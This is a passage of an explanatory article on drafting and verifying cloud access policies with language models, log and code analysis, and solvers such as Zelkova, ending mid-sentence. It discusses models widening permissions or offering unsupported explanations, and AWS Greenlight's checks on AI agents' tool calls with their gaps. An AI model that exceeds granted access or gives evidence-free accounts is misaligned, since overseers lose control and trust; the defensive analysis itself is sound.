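An error rate doesn't tell a reviewer what to look for. The mistakes below are common enough, or serious enough, to check for in every draft. Suppose Acme asks for a bucket policy that lets ReportJob read `finance/2026/` from the company's network and explicitly denies it the payroll files:

| Mistake | Example | Effect | Does a syntax check catch it? |
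|---|---|---|---|
| Widened wildcard | `s3:Get*` in place of `s3:GetObject` | ReportJob can also read old versions of the files | No |
| Dropped condition | The draft omits the limit to the company's network | Stolen credentials work from anywhere | No |
| Lost Deny statement | The draft omits the Deny on payroll | Any other policy that allows ReportJob to read payroll takes effect | No |
| Wrong principal | The draft names the developers' test role | The test role gets the access and ReportJob doesn't | No, if the test role exists |
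| Invented action name | `s3:ReadObject` in place of `s3:GetObject` | ReportJob can't read the files | Only if the checker has a list of real actions |

All five drafts can be valid JSON with every element in the right place. A syntax check accepts `s3:ReadObject` because it has the form of an action name. A validator that also checks names against AWS's real actions is worth running because it will reject this one, but it can't detect that Acme wanted a narrower action, a network limit or a different role.

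Several of these mistakes appeared in the experiments. When CodeLlama failed to repair a policy, it sometimes dropped a condition on network addresses. It also replaced the real principal with `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:root`, which refers to an entire account and uses the placeholder number from AWS's examples. Less severe failures included leaving out Deny statements. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe a subtler error in the principal, where a rule about "the assigned nurse" becomes a policy for anyone with the nurse role.

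Invented names seem to be less of a problem, at least in Rego. None of the 77 policies from Claude's single prompt used a field that didn't exist. An invented action in an Allow statement grants nothing, and somebody soon reports the missing access. In a Deny statement, it fails to block anything. If Acme tries to stop ReportJob from deleting files by denying `s3:RemoveObject`, ReportJob can still use the real action, `s3:DeleteObject`, wherever another statement allows it.

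Models can also choose a real but wrong action, which even a validator with a full list of actions will accept. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Vatsal Gupta, a researcher on the Rego study, gives the example of a rule meant to restrict deletion that ends up covering a different or broader operation. He also warns that models often make temporary access permanent by leaving out a time limit or an approval. The article gives no rates for these errors.

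Making policies valid more often doesn't remove the need to test their access decisions, as Mostofa and colleagues found with Reparo. Running ReportJob wouldn't catch every mistake either. If this bucket policy were ReportJob's only source of access, the wrong principal or the invented action would stop the nightly report and somebody would investigate, but the report would arrive as usual with any of the other three mistakes.

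## Finding the smallest set of permissions that still works

A policy can match a request exactly and still grant too much, because the person who made the request may not know what the program does. The program's code contains the calls it can make, its access logs record the calls it has made, and a language model can judge from code, documents and general knowledge which permissions the program probably needs. Each of these sources misses some permissions that another would reveal.

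### How software works out permissions from code

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot uses it to draft policies. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *IAM Policy Autopilot*, explain how the tool handles a program that uploads a file to S3:

1. It searches the code for calls to AWS and finds `client.put_object(Bucket=..., Key=...)`.
2. It works out which service the call is for. This isn't always obvious, because 1,257 of AWS's 14,283 operation names belong to more than one service. Both S3 and a media service have an operation called `PutObject`, but only S3's version takes a `Bucket` and a `Key`.
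3. It looks up the operation in AWS's official reference, which lists the permissions needed. One operation can need several.
4. It adds permissions that services need behind the scenes. If the bucket uses the customer's own encryption key, S3 asks the key service for a data key on the program's behalf. The program's role then needs `kms:GenerateDataKey`, even though nothing in the code mentions encryption. One such request can trigger another, so the tool repeats this step until it finds nothing new.
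5. It writes the policy, with an asterisk for any bucket or file name it can't determine.

The same code always produces the same policy, unless AWS's reference has changed. The tool also records which line of code led to each permission, so a reviewer can check why it is there.

Static analysis can miss a call if the program chooses the operation's name while running, since the name may never appear in the code. It can also miss calls that go through another developer's library. The list of behind-the-scenes permissions, which AWS experts compile by hand, is also incomplete. One of the researchers' test programs queried Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, which then needed permission to fetch temporary database credentials. The list didn't include that permission, so the program failed until the researchers added it.

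The opposite error is to include permissions for code that never runs. For ReportJob, the asterisks would be a bigger problem. Autopilot would correctly find that the program reads S3 objects, but might let it read every object in every bucket, far more than the model's draft for `finance/*` allowed. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) describes an update that lets the tool take the bucket's name from a company's Terraform files. That would limit ReportJob to `acme-data`, where it could still read the payroll data.

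### What 789 applications had and what they needed

The same kind of analysis can measure how much unnecessary access programs already have. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) did this for serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. The study started with 167,290 GitHub projects tagged "serverless" and kept those with at least ten stars that used the Serverless Framework, a popular tool. After removing applications that couldn't be analyzed or that declared no access policy, it had 789 AWS applications with 1,293 functions.

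Their tool, PrivLess, compares the permissions each function has with the ones its code appears to need. If G is the set of actions the developer granted, with wildcards written out in full, and R is the set required, the excess is

G \ R, everything in G that is not in R

PrivLess finds R by tracing each function's calls to AWS and looking them up in a table of permissions. The researchers built the table by combining six methods, giving more weight to AWS's official list of actions than to patterns in its documentation.

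PrivLess then adjusts R in two passes, because code analysis makes mistakes. The first pass removes any permission that the developer didn't grant, on the assumption that the application already works. This gets rid of false matches, such as calls that appear only in test code. The second pass, which the researchers call augmentation, restores a permission the developer granted if three conditions hold:

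- The function already uses that service.
- PrivLess hasn't found another function in the application that needs the permission.
- The permission fits the kind of access the function has, so a function that only reads can't regain permission to write.

Suppose ReportJob were one of these functions, and its developer had allowed it to read objects, delete them and read their tags. If the code only reads objects, PrivLess would remove the permission to delete. It would probably keep the permission to read tags, although there is no direct evidence that ReportJob needs it.

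Developers had granted the applications 538,390 permissions in total, but PrivLess found they needed only 1,896, or 99.65% fewer. This figure is misleading for a typical application, because the 184 applications with wildcards in their actions held about 98% of all the permissions. One wildcard can grant hundreds of actions to every function. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications (47.7%), including 44.1% of the applications without wildcards, so many applications would still have excess permissions if wildcards were banned.

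One common cause of unneeded permissions was that functions shared a policy. In 699 of the applications, every function had the same one, so a function that only listed records could often delete them too. Other permissions were left over from plans or belonged to a different program. A photo application gave all 18 of its functions seven face recognition permissions that none of them used. In a restaurant application, 517 of the 570 permissions were for deploying new versions of the software, which is the job of the deployment system, not the functions that take orders.

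Some of the excess permissions were dangerous. PrivLess found that 93 of 789 applications had permissions that could help an intruder gain further access, while only 19 needed any. The article gives the 93 as 18.8% of applications, but the correct figure is 11.8%. Another 12 applications had permissions that could help an intruder avoid detection, for example by deleting alarms, and none needed them.

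The researchers tested the reduced policies on a few applications. On AWS, 16 functions worked with the developer's policy, and 15 of them also worked with the reduced one. The article reports a lower success rate of 21 out of 31, which counts functions that failed in the same way under both policies as successes and functions that couldn't be tested as failures. Across AWS and a local simulation of it, the researchers found one function that the reduced policy broke, because PrivLess had missed a call the function made through a third-party library.

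These are public projects, and some are beginner templates, so companies' private systems may be better or worse. The count also covers only actions, so `finance/*` and `finance/2026/*` each count as one permission, and PrivLess's measure would show no excess in Acme's wide draft. Nearly 80% of the applications used wildcards in their resource names, but the figures above don't show how much unnecessary data those wildcards exposed.

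### Autopilot against a model

In November 2025, AWS released Autopilot, a free tool that drafts a baseline policy from a program's code. An AI coding assistant writes the program, calls Autopilot, and puts the drafted policy into the files that set up the application. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (AWS, 2025), the blog post that introduced the tool, says the policies "prioritize functionality over minimal permissions" and that developers should review and narrow them. It also warns that the assistant may change the policy before using it. In the post's example, the assistant improves the policy by replacing permission to upload to any bucket with permission for the one the program uses. The assistant could also make the policy worse, so a reviewer needs to check the final version and not just Autopilot's output.

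Filieri and colleagues compared Autopilot with Claude Opus 4.6 by having both write policies for ten small programs, each written in four languages. Autopilot's policies worked for nine of the ten. When the researchers asked only for a policy, Claude's worked only 25% of the time, mostly because it put placeholders where real names should have been. When they told it to use an asterisk for anything it didn't know, the rate rose to 90%, but adding unrelated project files to the prompt lowered it to 83%.

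The researchers also found the smallest set of actions that let each program run, by removing actions until the program failed. On average, Claude's policies allowed about 1.45 times as many actions as necessary. Autopilot's allowed 2.2 to 4.4 times as many, depending on the language, and the best combination of AWS's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many.

They then tested 12 parts of a working chatbot. For each part, they replaced the developers' policy with a generated one, ran the chatbot, looked for refusals in the logs and put the original back:

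| Source of the policies | Parts that worked | Total actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Already in use | 937 |
| Autopilot | 11 | 586 |
| Claude, told to use asterisks | 11 in all five trials | 814 |
| Claude, with no such advice | 1 in all five trials | 420 |

The developers allowed about 60% more actions than Autopilot, which makes Autopilot's total about 37% lower than theirs, not about 60% lower as the article's summary states. Claude's total of 814 is less alarming than it looks, because three of its 12 policies account for 585 of those actions. In six of the other nine, Claude allowed fewer actions than Autopilot.

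The researchers work for AWS and were testing its tool. They asked Claude for a working policy without mentioning least privilege, so Claude might have granted fewer permissions if they had.

The most useful result is that Autopilot and Claude made different mistakes. Autopilot missed a permission to read the chatbot's settings because the call went through a library. Claude recognized what the library did and included the permission, but usually guessed the wrong name for the setting. In one of the small programs, Claude almost always left out a hidden encryption permission that Autopilot included. So a company could run both and investigate wherever they disagree. If both leave out a permission, a test run may still reveal it.

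Sherman's University of Massachusetts project, *Evaluating Automated IAM Policy Generation for Serverless Cloud Applications*, also compared policies written by models with those written by developers. Its abstract mentions trade-offs between security and functionality but gives no figures.

### Narrowing a policy from its logs

Code often can't show which files a program will open, because the names arrive while it is running. Logs can. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, describe a tool from AWS that narrows an existing policy to fit the requests in a log. If P is the old policy and R is now the set of logged requests, the new policy P′ must satisfy

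R ⊆ requests allowed by P′ ⊆ requests allowed by P

The tool matches each request to the Allow statement that permitted it, then narrows each statement as far as it can while still allowing the requests matched to it. It keeps the policy's structure, so a person can compare the two versions. If the model wrote a policy that allowed ReportJob to access `finance/*`, but ReportJob had read only files under `finance/2026/`, the tool could correct the mistake by narrowing access to that folder.

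The permissions depend on how the tool generalizes from the log. Allowing only the exact files in the log would be too narrow, and even allowing everything with their shared prefix can be. If the log covers January to September and the monthly folders run from `01` to `09`, a tool that compares names character by character would allow `finance/2026/0*`, and the report would fail in October, when the folder is `10`.

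D'Antoni and colleagues tested the tool on three months of logs from 11 roles in AWS accounts that their coworkers volunteered. It removed between 50% and 99% of each role's allowed actions, with an average of 76%. To see whether the new policies were too strict, the researchers wrote each one from only the first part of its log and then checked it against the whole log. With the first 5%, the policies for six roles already allowed every request. With 10%, one role's policy allowed only 62% of requests, because the program had created its resources early on and moved or deleted data later. With half of each log, all 11 policies allowed every request. Six weeks of activity therefore predicted the next six weeks well for these roles, but the test can't show what happens to a job that runs once a year.

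A log never determines a single correct policy. In *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter*, Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool could remove any selection of the unused permissions and still fit the log. Their tool looks for general conditions. For example, if every reviewer for a conference has opened only papers in their own subject area, it adds a rule that they may open only those. To test the tool, they loosened eight rules, and it found suitable general conditions for six. But such a pattern can be a coincidence, and the log can't show whether someone will need to review a paper from another area next month.

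Some tools that draft policies from logs also leave out necessary permissions. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a feature that drafts a policy from up to 90 days of logs. The draft doesn't identify actions on data, such as reading an S3 object, so an administrator would have to add ReportJob's only necessary permission by hand. It also omits `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to a service. The feature examines refused requests as well as successful ones, so a draft might include access that was rightly refused. AWS recommends choosing the shortest possible period to make the feature run faster, but a shorter period is more likely to miss rarely used permissions.

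### What a 90-day log leaves out

Suppose a program uses a permission once a year, and the date is equally likely to fall on any day. A 90-day log misses it with probability

275 / 365 ≈ 75%

If a company has ten such permissions and removes everything that doesn't appear in the log, it will lose between seven and eight of them on average. If the dates are unrelated, the chance that all ten appear in the log is about one in a million.

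A longer log helps a lot with annual jobs but less with emergencies, which don't follow a calendar. In the last column, the need arises once a year on average but at irregular times, so the chance of missing it in a log of w days is e^(−w/365):

| Length of log | Chance of missing a fixed annual job | Average number lost out of ten | Chance of missing an irregular need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 75% | 7.5 | 78% |
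| 180 days | 51% | 5.1 | 61% |
| 365 days | 0% | 0 | 37% |
| 730 days | 0% | 0 | 14% |

Reviews and annual jobs often have fixed dates, which can make the problem worse. If Acme reviews permissions every April using a 90-day log, each year it will miss the job that closes the accounts in December.

Code analysis helps most with seasonal jobs, because the code for the December job is already there in April. But the analysis has to include that code, which may be in a different project or in a script on somebody's computer. Seasonal jobs are also harder to test. Filieri and colleagues left three parts of the chatbot out of their comparison because those parts ran on a schedule and the researchers couldn't start them on demand. Acme should ask the finance team which jobs run each quarter or year, and look for them in its scheduling software.

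Emergency permissions, such as permission to restore backups, need a different rule because they are supposed to go unused. Acme should list them separately, name someone responsible for each, and send an alert whenever anybody uses one. A practice run once or twice a year shows whether the access still works and records its use in the log. If nobody can describe the emergency a permission is for, Acme should treat it like any other unused permission.

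**Dependencies that nobody recorded** can be missing from all three sources. An auditor might take on ReportJob's role once a year and type commands by hand, so no code contains the calls, the log may not go back far enough to show them, and a model has nothing to read about them. The surest way to find such a dependency is to block the access in a way that is easy to undo and see whether anyone reports a problem.

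### Removing access in five steps

The hazards above suggest removing access gradually. Suppose ReportJob can read everything under `finance/*`, and Acme wants to limit it to the 2026 files.

1. **Mark.** Record which access seems unnecessary, what the evidence is, how many days the log covers and who is responsible for the role. Nothing changes yet.
2. **Warn.** Tell the people responsible for the program and the data what will stop working and when. "Does anything use ReportJob to read accounts from before 2026?" is easier to answer than a question about a policy. A lack of replies doesn't prove that nobody needs the access.
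3. **Disable reversibly.** Add a Deny statement and leave the old Allow in place.
4. **Wait.** Watch for refusals until every known job has run at least once, which can take a year. For emergency access, hold a practice run.
5. **Delete.** Narrow or remove every Allow that grants the unwanted access, then remove the Deny. In the opposite order, the access would come back for a while.

For step 3, Acme could attach this statement to the role:

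```json
{ "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/finance/2026/*" }
```

`NotResource` applies the Deny to everything not listed, including files in other buckets, which suits ReportJob because it should read only the listed files. The Deny also overrides any grant in the bucket policy. If Acme only deleted the role's own Allow, such a grant could still let every request through, and Acme would wrongly conclude that nobody needed the old accounts. An administrator can restore access by removing one statement.

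*Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) describes a system that adds a restrictive policy on top of the existing ones, because editing them might introduce mistakes. D'Antoni and colleagues built a version of their tool that writes a Deny statement from a list of unused actions. At first it denied everything for all six roles they tried, because it looked for a prefix shared by all the unused action names, and names from different services had none. A Deny statement therefore needs as much checking as an Allow statement. A version that could list actions separately reduced the allowed actions by 57% on average.

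The Deny protects the old accounts from the day it takes effect, so a long wait in step 4 adds little security risk. The main risk is that somebody deletes the statement during a cleanup, and a label with its purpose and end date makes that less likely. If an unused permission is especially dangerous, such as permission to rewrite policies, Acme should block it first and send the warning the same day.

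Refusals are useful only if somebody sees them. Filieri and colleagues made their small test programs stop when AWS refused a request, so that errors couldn't go unnoticed. A program that skips files it can't open might produce an incomplete report every night that the finance team mistakes for a complete one. During the wait, Acme should check the logs for refusals and the report for missing figures. It should also change one role at a time, so that it's clear which change caused a problem.

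### Where a model helps

Software can list unused permissions quickly, but it can't easily show why somebody granted them. A model can search code, old tickets and documentation for the reason. For the restaurant application, it might find that the 517 deployment permissions belonged to the system that installs new versions. This would give the developers a specific question to ask before removing those permissions.

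A model can also look for the person responsible for a role. The employee who created it may have left, but the project's history may show who last changed the program, and a ticket may name the team that asked for access. The model can then draft the warning in terms the owner will understand. Nobody appears to have measured how often models identify the right owner.

The main danger is that the model gives a plausible explanation without evidence. If an administrator asks why ReportJob can read the 2025 accounts, the model might answer that financial reports often compare one year with the last. That guess is reasonable, but an administrator who took it as fact would leave the unnecessary access in place. Acme should require the model to cite a line of code, a ticket or a document for each explanation, and to say so when it finds none. A person can then check the reference and ask the finance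 team whether the report includes last year's figures.

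## Checking what a change allows before it is made

By treating a policy as a logical formula, a policy checker can work out every request the policy would allow before anyone applies it, and compare the result with the policy already in force. This reveals excess access that the nightly report can't.

### From a policy to a formula

The checker turns each statement into a condition that a request either meets or doesn't. ReportJob's narrow policy has one statement, which becomes

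N: a = `s3:GetObject` and r begins with `acme-data/finance/2026/`

Here a is the action and r is the resource, without the standard prefix that AWS puts before a bucket's name. The formula omits the principal because it is always ReportJob. The policy allows a request exactly when the request satisfies the formula. Reading `finance/2026/09/ledger.csv` satisfies N, but deleting it doesn't.

A longer policy needs a formula for each statement. If A₁ to Aₘ stand for the Allow statements and D₁ to Dₙ for the Deny statements, the whole policy is

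P = (A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This is AWS's rule that a request needs at least one Allow and no Deny. A limit to the company's network adds a requirement about the address the request comes from.

The checker can combine whole policies in the same way to work out ReportJob's effective access.

### Comparing the old policy with the new one

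Suppose the narrow policy N is in force, and an administrator asks a model to tidy it up. The model returns a policy W that allows `finance/*`. The checker looks for two kinds of request:

- **Added access** satisfies W ∧ ¬N, "new and not old".
- **Lost access** satisfies N ∧ ¬W, "old and not new".

Each kind may or may not exist, so a comparison has four possible outcomes:

| Added access | Lost access | The new policy is | Example of a new policy for ReportJob |
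|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equal | Two statements that together still cover exactly `finance/2026/*` |
| Yes | No | Wider | `finance/*` |
| No | Yes | Narrower | `finance/2026/09/*` |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable | `finance/2027/*` |

The model's draft is simple enough to check by hand. It adds access to objects whose names begin with `finance/` but not with `finance/2026/`, such as `finance/2019/payroll.csv`. It removes no access, because every name that begins with `finance/2026/` also begins with `finance/`, so the draft is wider than the old policy.

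A request to read `finance/2019/payroll.csv` is a witness request, a concrete example of the difference. The finance team doesn't need to know any logic to say whether ReportJob should be able to read that file. Acme can also keep the request as a test case that the policy should deny, or give it to the model with an instruction to correct the draft, much as CloudFix uses a solver to show a model which statement is at fault. The checker has only the policy's text, with no list of Acme's files, so it might return a name that doesn't exist, such as `finance/x`. Checking the added access against a list of the bucket's contents would find a real file.

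An outcome other than "equal" doesn't mean the change is wrong, since people usually request a change to add access. In January, Acme will need to replace 2026 with 2027 in the policy, and the correct new version will be incomparable with the old one.

To find out whether a difference is wanted, Acme has to compare the draft with the specification, which it can do using the same method. With L as the floor and U as the ceiling, the checker looks for requests that are under-grants (L ∧ ¬P) or over-grants (P ∧ ¬U). If it finds neither, the policy meets the specification for every request the formulas cover.

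### How 20 tests can miss 10,500 files

Suppose `finance/` holds 12,000 objects, of which 1,500 are under `2026/`. The model's draft exposes the other 10,500. One way to measure how similar two policies are is to divide the number of objects both allow by the number at least one of them allows:

|N ∩ W| / |N ∪ W| = 1,500 / 12,000 = 0.125

The result is 1 for identical policies and 0 for policies with nothing in common.

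Now suppose Acme tests the draft with these 20 requests:

| Test requests | Expected decision | Narrow policy | Model's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 reads of files under `finance/2026/` | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 4 reads of files under `hr/` and `legal/` | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| 4 attempts to delete files under `finance/2026/` | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| 4 reads of files in other buckets | Deny | Deny | Deny |

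The draft passes every test, even though ReportJob shouldn't see seven out of eight of the files it can read under the draft. The list of tests is sensible, but none of them covers another year, so adding more tests of the same four kinds wouldn't help.

Testing one random file from `finance/` would have an 87.5% chance of exposing the mistake, but Acme would have to think to test that folder. AWS makes a similar point about application policies, saying that checking questions such as whether Alice can view a certain document "only catches obvious issues".

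### Zelkova and the solvers behind it

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al.) describes how Zelkova, AWS's policy checker, translates policies into formulas and compares them. Zelkova uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, with built-in rules for particular kinds of data. If the solver finds such values, they form the witness request. If it proves that there are none, no request has the property, including requests that nobody thought of.

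According to *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, a summary of a talk, Zelkova's formulas use rules for strings, regular expressions (patterns that text can match), integers and fixed-length sequences of bits. Zelkova uses several solvers, including Z3 and CVC4. In the preface to a book published by Manning, the author recalls giving an early version two policies and getting one of the outcomes in the table above: the policies were effectively the same, one was more permissive, or they weren't comparable.

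Some policies are too hard for a solver to compare in a reasonable time. Backes and colleagues note that Zelkova solves a PSPACE-complete problem. Every known method for such problems takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the input grows. Most real policies are far from the worst case, but a solver can still run out of time. A check that ends without an answer hasn't shown the change to be safe, so Acme should treat it as a failure.

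*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk, presents a simplified checker based on the Zelkova paper, then argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. This is a fair point about policies like ReportJob's, because a short program that compares the beginnings of file names would catch the model's mistake. Such a program is harder to write correctly when policies combine Deny statements, exceptions and network limits. Someone who already has a solver-based checker also gains little by using a weaker method.

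A proof is most useful when a company has to promise that something can never happen, because however many test requests are refused, another might still be allowed. Stedi, which stores data for its customers, must be able to show that its own accounts can never read that data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the checker built on Z3 for this purpose.

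### The checks in Access Analyzer

AWS customers can use Zelkova through IAM Access Analyzer, which has three checks suited to reviewing a draft:

| Check | What it determines | Use for Acme |
|---|---|---|
| No new access | Whether the new policy allows anything the existing one doesn't | Compare a draft with the policy in force, or with a ceiling |
| Access not granted | Whether a policy allows any of the listed actions or resources | Confirm that ReportJob can't read payroll files |
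| No public access | Whether a resource policy opens the resource to the public | Check changes to the policy on `acme-data` |

An administrator can run the first check from the command line:

```
aws accessanalyzer check-no-new-access \
  --existing-policy-document file://old.json \
  --new-policy-document file://new.json \
  --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY
```

The check fails when `old.json` contains the narrow policy and `new.json` contains the model's draft. It detects only added access, so it would pass a draft that removed all of ReportJob's permissions. To find lost access, the administrator can swap the two files and run the check again. AWS also describes a way to see, before deploying a proposed storage bucket policy, who would have access under it.

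Checking a change by comparison requires a statement of what access is intended, and few companies write formal specifications. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains how Access Analyzer avoids the need for one. The tool finds general facts about who can reach a resource, such as "an outside account can read this bucket", and the customer says which of them are intended. This is much easier than writing a specification, but somebody still has to know who should have access.

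Software can check for public access without being told what to look for, because hardly anyone wants payroll data on the internet. But it can't determine from the policies whether ReportJob should read the 2019 accounts, so AWS goes too far when it writes that with Zelkova "you no longer need to think about what questions to ask".

Even "public" needs a precise definition. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova calls a policy public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. A simpler check might look only for `0.0.0.0/0`, which means every address. An administrator could get around that check by listing `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`, which each cover half of the addresses. AWS defines access as public if it extends beyond a small set of trusted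 parties, but the paper points out that counting each address as a separate party could make an ordinary policy look public.

### Cedar, a language designed for checking

A language with fewer features is easier to translate into logic. AWS built Cedar, its language for access rules inside applications, with this kind of analysis in mind. If Acme had its own document application, a Cedar rule for ReportJob might look like this:

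```
permit (
  principal == Role::"ReportJob",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource
) when { resource.path like "finance/2026/*" };
```

Cedar has no loops or general regular expressions, and its designers made sure that a complete logical translation exists. Rego allows much more general programs, which makes a complete translation harder. Cedar's restrictions make some rules people might want awkward or impossible to express.

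Analysis software for Cedar can compare two sets of rules, as Zelkova does. It can also find a `permit` rule that has no effect because a `forbid` rule covers every request it would allow. That often means one of the two rules contains a mistake.

Cedar's analysis relies on a schema, which lists the kinds of user, action and resource in the application and the information recorded about each. A proof covers only requests that fit the schema, so it can't reveal a mistake like the one about band members in AutoCedar's example.

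### Counting how much wider a policy is

A wider policy could allow access to one more file or ten thousand. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) describes Quacky, a research tool that measures the difference. It translates AWS and Azure policies into formulas and counts the requests, up to a chosen length, that satisfy each formula.

These are possible requests, so the count can differ enormously from the number of real files. Suppose file names can contain 64 different characters. The narrow policy fixes five more characters of the name than the wide one does, so among possible names of any given length, the wide policy allows

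64⁵ ≈ 1.07 billion

times as many. Among Acme's actual files, it allows only eight times as many.

The count of possible names is useful when Acme has no list of files, or when it wants to know what a policy would allow as people add more. The count of 10,500 files is better for estimating the damage a mistake could do today, but it counts a picture of a cafeteria menu the same as the payroll. A reviewer should therefore see the total and a few example files, starting with the most sensitive.

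### Greenlight: checking what an agent may do

AWS has extended the method from access policies to the behavior of AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026. It works in four stages:

1. Greenlight starts by denying the agent all tools and network destinations, and the company chooses which ones to allow.
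2. A language model drafts rules from materials such as the company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. The company can see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked.
4. After somebody approves the rules, software outside the agent checks each tool call against them.

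The model therefore writes the rules but doesn't determine whether they are consistent, a division of work AWS describes as "LLMs generate, automated reasoning verifies". For Acme, a rule could let an agent apply a policy only after a person has approved it. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that Greenlight's rules can depend on earlier steps in this way, and that its solver considers every order in which the agent could call its tools. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that Greenlight looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action.

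A proof is valuable because it covers all the scenarios that the formulas represent. Press coverage both understates and overstates this guarantee. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, writes that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any, but one scenario would prove nothing about the others. Wheatley also describes agents that always follow the rules, without stating the assumptions this depends on.

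AWS's documentation states those assumptions, according to Dickson, who praises it for doing so. The most important ones for access changes are:

- **Tools report the truth.** If Acme's ticket system wrongly reports that a manager approved a change, the agent can apply it without breaking the rule.
- **The rule uses the right names.** A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a rule about `finance` may not apply to `Finance`.
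- **The agent has no other way in.** The permission check covers only the runtime and gateway the customer specifies, and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different gateway.

Some checks also end without a conclusion. Dickson's main reservation is that mathematics can show that the rules are consistent with each other but not that they are the right rules. Many companies keep their rules in old folders or in the memory of a few long-serving employees, along with exceptions that nobody wrote down. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, points out that a limit on refunds is easy to enforce, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

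Greenlight is new, and the companies that Pogorelec names as early users mostly describe plans. No public evidence yet shows how many bad actions it stops in practice or how often it blocks good ones.

### What a proof leaves out

Policy checkers for ordinary access changes have similar limits. A checker can be right about the formulas it receives while Acme's data is still exposed:

| What goes wrong | Example | What would catch it |
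|---|---|---|
| The intention is wrong | The finance team approves `finance/*` without realizing that it includes payroll | Asking whoever is responsible for payroll |
| A resource has a misleading name | Somebody saves payroll data as `finance/2026/misc.csv` | Scanning the contents of files |
| A policy is missing | Acme checks the role's policy but not the bucket's, which already allows `finance/*` | Collecting every policy that applies |
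| The formula omits a feature | The checker ignores limits on network addresses | Reading the checker's list of unsupported features |

The last problem can be hard to notice because the checker still gives an answer. Suppose the old policy lets ReportJob read the files only when it connects from Acme's network, and the model's draft drops that condition. A checker that ignores network limits translates both policies into the same formula and reports that they are equivalent.

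When a checker looking for added access finds a feature it doesn't support, it should assume that the new policy allows everything it might allow and that the old policy allows only what it certainly allows. In this example, the checker would then report possible new access for a person to investigate. This method is safe but produces false alarms, for instance when both policies contain the same unsupported condition. Reviewers will start to ignore the alarms if there are too many, so a checker that supports more of the policy language saves work as well as catching more mistakes.

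### Indirect routes

A comparison can show that no policy lets a principal read a file directly, even though the principal can reach it in two or three permitted steps. This indirect route is also called a privilege escalation path.

Suppose Acme's developers need to release new versions of the nightly program, and a model drafts a policy for their role, DevDeploy. The policy lets them create a small cloud program, run it, and use `iam:PassRole` to give it any role in the account that such programs may use. A developer could write a program that copies the payroll files, give it a role that can read them, and run it. A checker that looks only for direct access to those files by DevDeploy will correctly find none, but it will miss this indirect route.

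Permission to attach policies can give a developer even more access. If DevDeploy can attach any policy to itself, a developer can give the role full access to the account, except where a guardrail policy prevents it. The change that grants this permission might be a single line that doesn't mention a file.

A checker can find these routes by drawing the account as a graph. Each principal is a point, and an arrow runs from u to v if u can obtain v's access. Arrows have several sources:

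| Permission | Arrow it creates |
|---|---|
| Take on a role | From the principal to that role |
| Hand a role to a service and control what the service runs | From the principal to that role |
| Edit another role's trust policy, with permission to take on roles | From the principal to that role |
| Attach any policy to oneself | From the principal to a point that stands for full access |

To find everything DevDeploy can reach, software starts at DevDeploy and follows every arrow, then every arrow from the points it has found, until it finds nothing new. It needs to follow each arrow only once, so the search is quick even with thousands of roles. If R(u) is the set of points it finds, including u itself, then

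access u can obtain = all direct access of the principals in R(u)

The policy checker determines whether a principal can take each single step, and the graph search joins those steps into routes. Acme can run the search before and after a proposed change and compare the results.

One new arrow can grant far more access than its own policy shows, because everyone who can reach its start can then reach everything beyond its end. If 40 principals can reach u and v can reach 25 roles, counting u and v themselves, an arrow from u to v creates up to 40 × 25 = 1,000 new pairs of a principal and a role it can use. Different teams may have approved the other arrows years earlier, each for a good reason. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that the starting points for such routes aren't rare in public serverless applications.

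For DevDeploy, the best correction is to limit `iam:PassRole` to ReportJob. This removes the arrows to all the other roles but leaves the one to ReportJob. No policy can remove that arrow while developers release the nightly program by themselves, because anyone who controls what ReportJob runs can read any data it can. Acme has to accept this or require a second person to approve each new version of the program.

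### Why no program can find every route

The graph search covers only principals and arrows that already exist. A principal that can create roles or rewrite policies can also change the graph, so the number of possible routes may be unlimited.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table with a row for each principal, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes principals and objects. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it.

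They showed that no program can answer this correctly for every possible table and set of commands. The proof builds an access system that imitates a computer:

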